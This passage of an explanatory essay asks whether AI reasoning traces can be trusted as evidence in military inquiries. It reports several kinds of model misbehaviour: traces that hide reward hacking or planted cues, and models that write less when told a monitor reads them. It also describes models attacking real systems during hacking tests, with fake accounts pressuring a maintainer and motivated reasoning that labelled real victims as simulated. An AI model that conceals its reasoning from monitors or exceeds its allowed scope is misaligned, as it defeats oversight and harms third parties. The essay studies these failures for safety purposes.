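A defender of traces can point out that a model doesn't have to work out a patient's sex, so METR's argument doesn't imply that the trace would mention it. METR warned that traces may not reveal simple behaviour, such as considering a protected characteristic when reviewing a CV or telling users what they want to hear. Bürger and colleagues expect traces to become reliable when the model must spend many consecutive steps on the factor itself. They think Emmons and colleagues very likely tested tasks of that kind.

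The two sides therefore disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. An investigator has to ask whether the model needed to write out its reasoning to use the suspected factor, and a long calculation elsewhere in the trace does not answer that question. Bürger and colleagues studied only models with up to 31 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. Their method gives rates over many runs, so it cannot establish whether a factor influenced a particular answer.

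### Frontier models have become harder to read

The necessity condition depends on how much a model can do without written reasoning, and that amount rose sharply in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured it using competition mathematics. It estimated how long a person would need to solve problems that a model has a 50% chance of solving without written reasoning. The estimate was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute notes that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result.

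Astra is also much better than earlier models at controlling its trace when instructed to. Testers measure this controllability by telling a model, for example, to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words in its trace, and checking whether it complies.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of problem solved without writing (UK institute) | – | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
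| Instructions about the trace followed, in traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Instructions about the trace followed (UK institute) | – | 48% | 93% |

In March 2026, OpenAI found that reasoning models struggled to control their traces even when told they were being monitored, and concluded that such control was unlikely to be a major risk at the time. Astra came out six months later, but Google's models may have been able to control their traces earlier. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that in October Gemini 3.1 Pro still controlled its traces better than any current model, and that nobody knew about this ability when the model was released because the test did not yet exist.

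OpenAI also measures monitorability directly, by having one model read another's trace and answer a question about what the other model did. The score combines how often the reader catches a behaviour with how often it correctly reports that the behaviour is absent. Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most trace lengths. Much of the gap came from Astra writing shorter traces, some of which were empty or nearly empty, and the gap narrowed when Astra wrote more.

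In one set of health questions, the gap remained even for long traces. The testers had added a patient's opinion, much like the commander's remark in the warehouse file. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its traces looked independent of the opinion. Astra's final answers, however, mentioned the opinion more often than its predecessor's did. In Young's experiment with open-weight models, the traces mentioned the cue much more often than the answers did. A military that keeps only the traces or only the answers could therefore lose the disclosure with either kind of model.

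The UK institute could generally understand Astra's raw reasoning, but found that it was more compressed than earlier models' reasoning and more often contained phrases with no clear meaning. In long simulated cyber tasks, up to 80% of the supplier's summaries were missing. A platform that relied on summaries would have had little reasoning to store from those runs, even if it had kept everything it received.

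A fall in a monitorability score can be a measurement artefact. Guan and colleagues found that an earlier apparent drop, during another model's training, came largely from random variation in cases where the planted influence had little effect. Astra's decline is probably real, because OpenAI used their corrected method and separate tests of what the model can do without writing support the same conclusion.

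OpenAI expects it to continue. Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models can do more without writing when the underlying network predicts text better. Some design changes have the same effect, and further training can make traces more controllable. Developers want better prediction for its own sake, so they are unlikely to give it up to keep traces readable. A LessWrong post by draganover (2026), *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence for the same link and notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing moving beyond chain-of-thought monitoring. It also relays a report that Astra is a looped Transformer, which passes information through some layers more than once. If so, Astra can perform more steps before it has to write a token.

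A new design does not always make a model harder to monitor. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) compares Google's Gemma with a version that refines a whole passage at once instead of writing token by token. The two were about equally monitorable, although the new version wrote shorter traces. But a military cannot assume that a finding about one model holds for the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November, less than eleven weeks after Astra's, so a staff that had just tested Astra would already need to test its successor.

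### Training a trace to look good

Most reasoning models learn from rewards for their final answers. Korbak and colleagues explain that during this training the trace matters only to the extent that it leads to a good answer, so it can contain things the developer would penalise in an answer. This is why a trace sometimes reveals an intention to cheat. If the developer also starts to grade the trace, the model can improve its grade by behaving better or by writing less about its behaviour.

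An invented example shows how the second can happen. The reward is A + 0.2 × T, where A is the grade for the answer and T is the grade for the trace. A model follows the commander's remark about the warehouse, and the graders like the answer, so A is 1. A trace that mentions the remark looks improper and gets a T of 0, while a trace that argues only from the database label gets a T of 1. The total rewards are 1.0 and 1.2, so training makes traces that leave out the remark more common, although the remark affects the answer as much as before.

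Google's safety document for Gemini 4 Argon, as Cheng quotes it, reports such an effect in a small training run that was not part of any production model. When the training put pressure on the trace, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by a relative 26%, while words about hacking became 61% less common in its traces. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who judged the model by its traces would have thought it was improving. In a comparable run, after Google hid the traces from the grading, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

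Grading traces during training does not necessarily damage them as evidence. OpenAI once graded some traces by accident and concluded that this probably had not substantially affected monitorability. Redwood Research's outside assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, found that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the accident would otherwise have added. Avoiding such grading does not guarantee a readable trace either. OpenAI is fairly confident that Astra's training included no significant direct grading of traces, yet Astra's control over its traces grew during that training.

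Pressure can also be indirect. If people who rate answers can see the traces, they may rate an answer higher because its trace is neat, and the model learns from that rating. Korbak and colleagues decline to recommend that developers show traces to users, because doing so creates pressure to keep the traces presentable. OpenAI gave the same pressure as a reason for hiding its own. Using traces as evidence in inquiries would add to that pressure. A supplier would not want its model's text to embarrass a customer, and a procurement office might award marks for clear, lawful-sounding reasoning. The model could then learn to put a paragraph on civilian harm into every targeting answer, whether or not the harm affected its advice.

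An instruction in the prompt carries a similar risk without any training. In one of OpenAI's security tests, Astra was told in a message that a monitor was reading its trace, but was not asked to hide anything. It wrote substantially less, and the monitor caught its conduct substantially less often. A similar message made no clear difference in another test, so the effect depends on the setting. Still, a military that adds "explain your reasoning for any future investigator" to its standing instructions is asking the model to write for a particular audience, which the model may be good at. If the staff need a readable justification, it is safer to ask for it in the final answer and give no instructions about the trace.

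*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a training method that may help. It rewards a model when its trace carries more information about its own output. The method needs no monitor and no examples of good traces, so the model does not learn to write for a particular reader. It improved monitorability in three models whose traces earlier training had made less informative. The drawback for an inquiry is that a trace can predict an answer very well without naming everything that influenced that answer. A trace that argues from the ammunition label predicts the answer "military use likely", so it could earn a high reward without mentioning the remark.

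Guan and colleagues write that OpenAI aims to avoid strong training pressure on traces. A military could ask each supplier whether it follows the same policy and whether raters saw the traces of the model it is offering.

### Which staff tasks need writing

The experiments suggest a rough way to sort staff work, though none of them used military tasks and the sorting below is an inference.

| Task | Does the model need to write? | What the trace may establish | What it may leave out |
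|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a route with weak bridges and curfews | Probably, if many routes fail | Which routes it tried and why it rejected them | Why it tried one area first |
| Fuel for a convoy over several legs | Often, but perhaps not with the newest models | The figures and arithmetic | Why it chose a given reserve |
| Comparing two courses of action | In part | The comparisons it wrote out | An early preference for one of them |
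| Shortening an intelligence report | Usually not | Points it considered | Why it dropped a sentence |
| Judging whether a building is military | Usually not | Reasons that staff can check | An opinion or label that decided the answer |

In the fuel calculation, twelve trucks travel 80 km by road, 140 km over rough ground and another 60 km by road. They burn 40 litres per 100 km on roads and 55 on rough ground. Each truck needs 32 + 77 + 24 = 133 litres, so the convoy needs 1,596 litres, and a 15% reserve brings the total to about 1,835. If the trace contains these steps, a clerk can check each one. If a model of this kind also cannot get the total without them, an investigator has good reason to think the steps produced the answer.

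The investigator could not assume that Astra needed its trace to do the calculation. The calculation would take a person a few minutes, and Astra can solve, without writing anything, about half of competition problems that take a person half an hour. Its trace might still be accurate, but the necessity condition would no longer be a reason to think so. The route search is a safer example because it can require any number of steps, although an easy map might need only one or two.

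Suppose the prompt also mentions that the only fuel tanker holds 1,700 litres and that the commander wants to leave by noon. The model uses a 5% reserve, which gives a total of 1,676 litres, just within the tanker's capacity. The trace would show the 5%, and the investigator could see at once that the reserve was low. But it might not show that the model chose 5% to fit the tanker, because the model can choose 5% over 15% without writing out any steps, even if it needs them for the rest of the calculation.

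METR suggests making bad behaviour harder, so that a model has to use the trace to carry it out. A staff could do something similar for the warehouse by asking the model to list every observation of the building with its date and source, identify any that conflict, and only then give a view. More of the work would then be written down, and officers could check the list against the documents. The last step, from the list to "military use likely", would still be a short judgement, and the commander's remark could affect it without appearing in the trace.

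## How investigators and commanders can misread a trace

In the warehouse trace, the model writes "I found no later check" and "I will treat the label as current", much as a colleague would when explaining a decision. When a person writes "I checked", readers normally assume that the person either checked or lied. A model can write it because such sentences are common in the human text it learned from, and the counting experiments showed that the model may not have checked at all.

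Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, suspect that readers recognise phrases a human expert would use while working and infer that the answer must be right. A trace's length probably adds to this trust. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, cite psychological research showing that people favour longer and more detailed explanations, and suggest that some people trust a system simply because it provides explanations. Product labels can encourage this trust, as when Palantir lists its display of a model's reasoning under "Explainable".

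Kim and colleagues use "explanation" for any text that supports an answer, whether or not it describes how the model reached it. The warehouse trace is an explanation in that sense.

### Finding the sentence that mattered

An investigator who treats the trace as an account of the decision will look for the sentence where it went wrong. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether language models can tell from the text which steps affected another model's answer. They did not test human readers.

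They measured importance by letting the model continue many times from just before a step and from just after it:

importance = P(same final answer, continuing after the step) − P(same final answer, continuing before it)

Du and colleagues estimated each probability from 50 continuations. Suppose the model reaches "likely" in 20 of 50 continuations that start just before "I will treat the label as current", and in 45 of 50 that start just after it. The importance of that sentence is 0.9 − 0.4, or 0.5. Du and colleagues called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it changed the probability by more than 0.1.

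In one geometry problem, the model wrote two sentences about a possible error that look equally important to a reader. The probability of its eventual answer did not change when it wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, but rose from about 52% to 94% when it later wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A.

The main comparison used step-by-step answers to mathematics problems from a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with its reasoning mode off. Only 1.8% of the steps in the main test set were consequential. The best untrained reader scored about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Readers trained for the task did better, but mostly when the final answer was wrong. In those cases, 55–60% of the steps they rated most important (the top 0.5%) were consequential, close to the limit set by the noise. When the final answer was right, only 8–16%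 were, against a limit of 72%.

The higher figure is less reassuring for an inquiry into bad advice than it may seem. Du and colleagues note that in wrong responses the consequential step is often the one where the model states its answer, which is easy to find but explains very little. A step with no measured importance may also be essential to the argument. If the model would almost always have written that the database lists an ammunition store, writing it changes no probability, although the argument depends on it.

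Another of their experiments resembles the case of the commander's remark. They gave the model, now with reasoning on, 100 accounts of people's behaviour, chosen because a community of readers strongly agreed that the author was in the wrong. They then added a cue suggesting the opposite. Agreement with the cued view rose from 37% to 95%, while the share of responses containing at least one consequential step fell from 58% to 15%. Most of the cued traces therefore contained no decisive sentence for an investigator to find.

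### Visible reasoning and wrong advice

Kim and colleagues gave 308 people difficult factual questions and a language model's answers, some of them wrong. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, and with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. Agreement with wrong answers was high even without an explanation because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong.

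The explanations affected participants' stated willingness to ask follow-up questions more than their agreement. After a wrong answer, participants said they would probably ask a follow-up question 65.3% of the time without an explanation and 27.6% of the time with one. In a headquarters, this drop could matter more than the small rise in agreement, because an officer would learn the age of the database entry by asking a follow-up question.

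Links to sources had a better effect. When participants received links but no explanation, agreement with wrong answers fell to 68.2%, even though they clicked a link only about 28% of the time. Participants also relied less on answers that visibly contradicted themselves. For example, one wrong answer claimed that Brazil did have more than two-thirds of the population, then gave figures that put its share at about half.

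These explanations were not reasoning traces. Palod and colleagues tested real traces from DeepSeek R1 on hard mathematics and science exam problems. Their participants were high-school graduates who could follow the material but mostly could not solve the problems. Each judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
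|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summarised trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| After-the-fact explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the paper's figures, participants accepted wrong answers equally often with and without the raw trace. This does not support the abstract's claim that traces increase acceptance of answers whether or not they are correct. The rise in acceptance with after-the-fact explanations is also small, at about four judgements out of 100 with 25 people in each group.

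Participants in the study rated after-the-fact explanations of R1's answers as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer 83.0% of the time, even though a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written them. They rated R1's own trace as helpful 56.5% of the time. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, but only 55.8% of their judgements were correct.

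*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) also found that participants agreed with AI advice more often as its display became richer, but did not get better at telling good advice from bad. They followed right advice in 77.4% of cases, up from 67.8%, and overrode wrong advice in 35.4%, down from 43.8%.

Readers are especially likely to miss what a text leaves out. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read one chain of reasoning about a moral situation described in a picture and a short text. The researchers had put an error in some of the chains. Participants reported an error in 69.0% of chains with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39.4% of those missing an important premise. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound chains. A confident tone made them less likely to notice errors but left their agreement and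 trust almost unchanged.

Park's participants could at least compare the reasoning with the picture and text, which an investigator without the stored prompt could not do.

People who check the evidence may already distrust the system. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants who used the evidence reported relying less on the system, while those who used its explanations reported relying more. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Giving officers the evidence may therefore do little for those who trust the system most.

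### Soldiers and cadets

Civilians can rely far too much on AI advice. UC Merced's *Study: People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* (2024) reports that about two-thirds of participants in simulated life-or-death decisions changed their minds when a robot disagreed with them, although its advice was random. Two experiments with military participants found more resistance.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. They tended to discount advice because it came from a machine (algorithm aversion), especially when a strike risked high collateral damage. Adding "explainable AI" features reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation of the advice, though less aversion is an improvement only when the advice is good. A reader's comment on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), which reprints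 the abstract, describes the added information as three points of source data. If the comment is right, the features were closer to Kim's links than to a reasoning trace.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 university-educated members of the public of similar age. Participants had a few seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile, then received advice and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to follow wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials and the public in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for differences between the groups. Both groups rejected right advice much more often, in about 45% of trials.

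The cadets also considered how thoroughly the adviser, human or machine, had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when they heard that it had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when they heard that it was still in testing. This is encouraging, but the cadets had no written reasoning to read and could check the aircraft for themselves. An officer asking about the warehouse may have a page of reasoning but no picture to check it against.

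Experts can disagree about which mistake people made, even in a famous accident. Crootof writes that the crew of the USS Vincennes deferred to a system that marked an airliner as a fighter jet. Kahn and colleagues write that the system correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. The two accounts lead to opposite conclusions about whether crews should trust such systems more or less.

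### People misreport their reasons too

Kovite, a lawyer in the US Army Reserve, argues in *I, Black Box* (2019) that human decisions are much harder to explain than people think. One of her examples is research on split-brain patients, in whom surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of the brain. Researchers showed one patient's left hemisphere a chicken's foot and his right hemisphere a picture associated with snow. His left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, pointed to a shovel. The left hemisphere, which handles speech, had not seen the snow picture. When the researchers asked about the shovel, the patient said he would need it to clean out the chicken shed.

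People with intact brains do something similar. In one experiment, students memorised pairs of words. Those who had learned "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as the others to name Tide when asked for a laundry detergent, but none gave the words as a reason. They said they liked the box or their mother used it. In another experiment, participants looked at photographs of two women and chose the more attractive one, and the researcher sometimes secretly swapped the pictures. Participants noticed only a quarter of the swaps. When they missed one, they readily explained why they preferred the woman they had rejected.

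The detergent experiment closely resembles the planted-cue tests on models. But Kovite reports that people can often identify an influence if it was noticeable and seems plausible to them. An officer who heard the commander's remark might therefore admit that it mattered, although Kovite adds that people also favour accounts that make them look good.

She concluded in 2019 that machines that could explain themselves properly could be easier to correct than people. Language models' traces do not yet provide such explanations. In *Trust but Verify*, a study of language models in military decisions, the Air Force officer Perry (2026) also argues against holding machines to a higher standard than officers, who often rationalise their decisions afterwards. He still wants models to record their "digital thought processes" for later review, as a fighter jet's black box records flight data. He accepts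 that no existing model can reliably explain how it reached a decision.

A flight recorder takes its readings from sensors on the aircraft, whereas the model writes its own trace. A cockpit voice recorder would be a closer comparison, because it preserves what the crew said, and investigators compare those words with the instrument readings.

### Which safeguards carry over

Inquiries already have safeguards for dealing with witnesses who misremember, guess and flatter themselves. Some of these also work for models, and one works better for models than for people. Models are still harder to deal with because other safeguards depend on the witness having been present at the events and remembering them.

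| Safeguard | Why it helps with an officer | Does it work for a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Notes from the time | Hindsight has had less chance to change them | Yes, if the inquiry has the raw trace |
| Comparison with documents | It can expose false statements | Yes, using the interaction log |
| Looking for contradictions | They can reveal mistakes or lies | In part, because a consistent trace may omit a cause |
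| Past reliability | It shows how far to trust the witness | Yes, and hundreds of tests are possible on the same version |
| Separate witnesses | They may have seen different things | Poorly, because copies of one model share its faults |
| Cross-examination | The officer may recall unrecorded facts | No, because the model writes a new account |
| Oath and penalties | Lying has a personal cost | No |

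Investigators probably lose the most by being unable to cross-examine a model as they would an officer. An officer can remember hesitating before approving the target, even if nobody wrote it down. If an investigator asks the model whether a commander's remark affected its advice, the reply is only another after-the-fact explanation. But an inquiry can run the model again without the remark, which it cannot do with an officer.

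A record of what someone said can be useful even when nobody knows the reasoning that produced it. Kovite describes the 2015 American strike on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed about 40 civilians. Before the attack, a member of the air crew asked whether the people outside the building might be civilians. The person directing them from the ground replied that the Taliban controlled the compound, so the nine people there were hostile. The reply assumed what the crew had asked him to check. An inquiry can identify that error without knowing why he made it, and can use the reply as evidence of what the crew heard before they fired. It can use a trace that an officer read before approving a target in the same way.

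### Three errors at the warehouse

Suppose that soldiers enter the warehouse after an attack and find only flour. Investigators obtain the raw trace and find the sentence "I will treat the label as current". They report that the model relied on an outdated entry, and they blame whoever maintained the database. That may be correct. But the commander's remark was also in the prompt, and it may have made the model more likely to write that sentence. If it did, the investigators have found a real weakness in the argument but missed an important reason for the advice. They could reduce this risk by reading the stored prompt before the trace, so that they know about the remark before they form an explanation that leaves it out.

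The same trace could lead an inquiry to clear the commander too easily. It looks like careful analysis because it mentions the entry's age, the food report and the lack of imagery. The commander can therefore say that the system weighed the evidence and agreed with him. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* explains that a commander may appear negligent if he relies on his own judgement and is wrong, but can argue that he used the most advanced tool available if he follows an AI recommendation. If his remark helped produce the advice, however, the system's agreement partly reflected his own opinion.

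Investigators would need to ask whether he knew that the remark was in the prompt, and what he did about the gaps in the evidence. It could help him if he saw only the summary on the screen, but hurt him if he had read the doubts in the raw trace.

Staff can make another error when they try to prevent a repetition. They might correct the step named in the trace by telling the model to distrust old database entries. In the earlier invented figures, the remark raised the chance of "likely" from 48% to 69%. With the remark present, 70% of traces were about the label, and 90% of those led to "likely". Suppose the new instruction lowers the 90% to 50% and changes nothing else. The remark would still raise the chance of "likely", from 32% (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2) to 41% (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2).

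The staff would see a large improvement, from 69% to 41%, and might conclude that they had fixed the problem, but the remark would still add 9 percentage points. For a building with a recent label, the instruction would make no difference, and the remark would add the full 21 points on the same figures. Distrusting old entries is still sensible, as the Minab case suggests, but the staff would also need to keep commanders' expectations out of the prompt.

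### When a rationale counts as an explanation

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, sets out the evidence needed to treat a convincing account of a decision as an explanation. Wang separates predicting a decision, giving a plausible rationale for it, and explaining it. A system could do the first two, by predicting a choice from a statistical pattern and attaching a persuasive story, without identifying what produced the choice. The paper concerns language models' accounts of human choices, so it applies to a model's own advice only by analogy.

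Wang asks anyone who offers an explanation to specify the factor it is supposed to identify, such as a person's fear of losses. A test suited to that factor should then provide evidence that distinguishes the explanation from one a storyteller could write. If the explanation is that someone chose a gamble out of fear of losses, researchers can change which outcomes count as losses and see whether the choice changes as predicted. The claim should cover only the people and tasks tested.

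For the warehouse, the claim might be that the ammunition label produced the answer and the commander's remark did not. An investigator could give a second model the file and the answer "military use likely", and ask it for reasons. If officers found those reasons as convincing as the trace, they could not use the trace's persuasiveness as evidence that it explained the answer. Palod and colleagues made a similar comparison, and their participants preferred the second model's reasons. To support the claim about the label, the investigator would have to change the label and the remark separately and check the original model's answer each time. The result would apply to that model version and that kind of file.

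Wang accepts that a rationale may count as an explanation in a more practical sense if it helps someone understand or challenge a decision. An officer can use the warehouse trace this way by noticing the old label and asking for fresh imagery. An inquiry that says the label caused the advice makes a stronger claim. Wang also argues that the unreliability of human witnesses does not lower the standard, because psychologists treat people's reports of their reasons as data to test, not as direct access to causes.

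The three errors at the warehouse are predictions. No military inquiry is publicly known to have made any of them, or to have read a language model's reasoning trace at all. The documented misreadings come from experiments with volunteers and other language models. Kim's participants spent about a minute on each question, but an inquiry may have months, full access to the log, and lawyers with reasons to dispute the obvious reading. Investigators would also know from the start that the advice had ended in disaster and would be under pressure to find the sentence responsible for it, and none of the experiments tested people in that position.

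## Testing a trace by running the model again

The warehouse trace gives an old database label as the reason for "military use likely". An inquiry can test that reason by giving the same model the same file without the label and seeing whether the answer changes. It can test the commander's remark the same way, even though the remark doesn't appear in the trace. This replay test compares the model's answers to different inputs, so it works whether or not the trace is faithful.

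### Removing one factor

Investigators must first restore the system as it was, with the same model version, settings, standing instructions, question and retrieved documents. They then run the unchanged file many times to check whether the restored system behaves like the original. If only 3 of 100 runs produce "military use likely", either the staff received an unusual answer or the restoration is missing something, and the investigators should find out which before they change anything.

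Next they remove one factor, leave everything else alone, and run the file again as many times. Suppose the model answers "military use likely" in 86 of 100 runs with the commander's remark and in 31 of 100 without it. (These invented figures give the remark a larger effect than the 21 points in the earlier arithmetic.) The difference is 55 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance if someone repeated the experiment, is

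√(0.86 × 0.14 ÷ 100 + 0.31 × 0.69 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.058

The 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or roughly 44 to 66 points. Chance alone is therefore a very poor explanation for the difference. With 1,000 runs of each version and the same percentages, the interval would shrink to about 51 to 59 points.

Deleting the sentence also shortens the file and removes a mention of the commander. Investigators can check whether those changes matter by replacing the sentence with a harmless one, such as a note that the commander will visit on Tuesday. If the count stays near 31, his opinion about the warehouse made the difference, but if it rises to 80, something else about the sentence did.

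The label appeared in the trace, so the investigators should test its effect too, with and without the remark. The table shows invented counts of "likely" in 100 runs of each version.

| | Remark in the file | Remark removed |
|---|---|---|
| Label in the file | 86 | 31 |
| Label removed | 40 | 5 |

On these figures, the label that the trace mentioned was a real influence, because removing it lowers the count from 86 to 40. The trace left out the remark, which was about as strong an influence, since removing it lowers the count to 31. With 100 runs each, 40 and 31 are too close to show which influence was stronger. The separate reductions of 46 and 55 points add up to 101, but removing both factors lowers the count by only 81. Part of the effect therefore depends on the remark and the label being present together, so an inquiry can't divide the advice into a share for each.

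A long file contains many possible influences, and Karvonen and colleagues found that real causes can be phrases nobody would suspect. But if investigators test 20 phrases that have no effect, each at the 95% confidence level, they should expect about one to look influential by chance. They would need to confirm any surprising result with new runs.

### From a hundred runs to one

The 55 points describe how this model tends to treat this file, but they cannot show for certain what the original run would have produced without the remark.

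The counts do limit the answer if we treat them as exact percentages. By the formula that Bürger and colleagues used for the thyroid diagnoses, at least 55 of the 86 "likely" answers, or 64%, must have depended on the remark. At most 69, or 80%, could have depended on it. Only 14 runs did not give "likely" with the remark, so they can correspond to at most 14 of the 31 runs that gave it without the remark. The remaining 17 or more would have given "likely" either way.

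If nothing else distinguishes the original run from the reruns, the chance that the remark caused the advice is between 64% and 80%, before allowing for sampling error. An inquiry that has to decide what is more likely than not could perhaps use such a figure, but it could not state as a fact that the remark caused the advice.

Storing the random numbers that the software drew would not remove the uncertainty. Removing the remark changes the token probabilities, so the same random number may pick a different word early in the trace and thereby change the rest of it. Whether the new trace is what "would have happened" without the remark depends partly on how that phrase is defined.

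### What investigators took from the text

No military has publicly reported a replay test of advice to its staff. The closest examples come from 2026 investigations of models that attacked real systems during tests of their hacking ability. In these hacking tests, a model tries to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data.

On 30 July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. It added a fourth in September. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a separate case in its *Incident Report*. Its security staff discovered the case in July when they noticed unusual data leaving AISI's research systems. AISI had allowed internet access on purpose. Claude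 Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of 43 runs in which the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations.

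The traces repeatedly described the targets as simulated, which suggested a simple explanation. In July, Anthropic accepted that explanation for its own incidents and called them closer to operational failures. In September it withdrew this view, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

Anthropic found that the evidence in the transcripts did not support the traces' conclusions. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The investigators showed each result the model had received from its tools, on its own, to a fresh copy of the same model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In the original trace, Mythos 5 clearly labelled about 1% that way, treated 72% as part of a simulation, and did not address the question for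 the rest.

Part of that gap may exist because the original prompt falsely told the model it was offline, while the copies judged each result without that context. Still, the test shows that the model could recognise most of the evidence for what it was. An inquiry into the warehouse could run a similar test by showing the old database entry to fresh copies of the model and asking whether it supports a conclusion about present use. If most of them called it too old to rely on, investigators would have reason to look for something in the rest of the file that had made the label seem like stronger evidence.

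*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a further pattern that AISI found. The researchers asked models whether the maintainer was real and looked for 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the replies. In one reply, a model noticed that the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers use such assistants too. Every invalid argument the researchers found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have let the attack go ahead. Careless mistakes should favour both conclusions, so the researchers think Mythos 5 engaged in a form of "motivated reasoning". That inference seems reasonable, though readers who know the maintainer was real may also be slower to notice invalid arguments for that conclusion.

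A trace of this kind can mislead software as well as people. Anthropic tested a new monitor that checks traces for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the trace led it to classify the environment as simulated.

### What the replays added

If Mythos 5 attacked because it took the maintainer for a simulation, evidence that he was real should have stopped it. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by editing a summary of the model's earlier work. In a long task, software periodically replaces the earlier text with such a summary so that the model can continue. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise or that the internet was real.

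In some runs with each edited summary, the researchers let the model carry on with the task while another program simulated the results of its actions, so that nothing reached the real internet. In others, they stopped the model and asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise. After about four edits, on average, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it carried on with the task, it continued the attack in every run they observed, even with all 16 edits.

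When they also added a section telling the model not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 30%. Six of the seven models in this experiment, not just Mythos 5, frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people.

Anthropic found a similar gap in its own incident. Investigators replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, adding signs that the system was real. The share of traces that mentioned this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still took steps outside the exercise in roughly 45% of runs. The model could therefore change what it said about the system and still act the same way, even though a reader of the original trace would naturally have treated "this is a simulation" as the reason for the attack.

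Very clear evidence did change Mythos 5's behavior. When a tool result included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

Replays can also support a trace. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. Its assumption about permission therefore seems to have mattered, as the trace suggested.

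A third incident shows why investigators should run the unchanged file first. An internal research model broke into other organisations' systems, then found a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped. A reader of that trace might have concluded that the model would reliably stop once it recognised a real victim. In replays from the same point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, and when Anthropic replaced the name with a fictitious one, it never did. The real name evidently made the model more likely to stop, as the trace indicated, but the original run was unusual.

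Anthropic also inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in the text, but 40% of the time when three of the model's own turns came after it. If a staff puts a rule about civilian buildings at the start of a long session, finding the rule in the log will not show that it still had much effect when the model assessed the warehouse. Replaying the session with and without the rule could measure its effect at that point.

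These runs began partway through a task, so the model continued from text it had already written. Anthropic notes that some of the bad conduct in the runs may have carried over from that text. The same problem would arise if investigators kept the first half of the warehouse trace and removed the remark only from the prompt. The remark might already have shaped the sentences they kept, as the patient's sex did in Bürger and colleagues' experiment. To measure the remark's whole effect, investigators have to rerun the model from the officer's question.

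### Asking the model why

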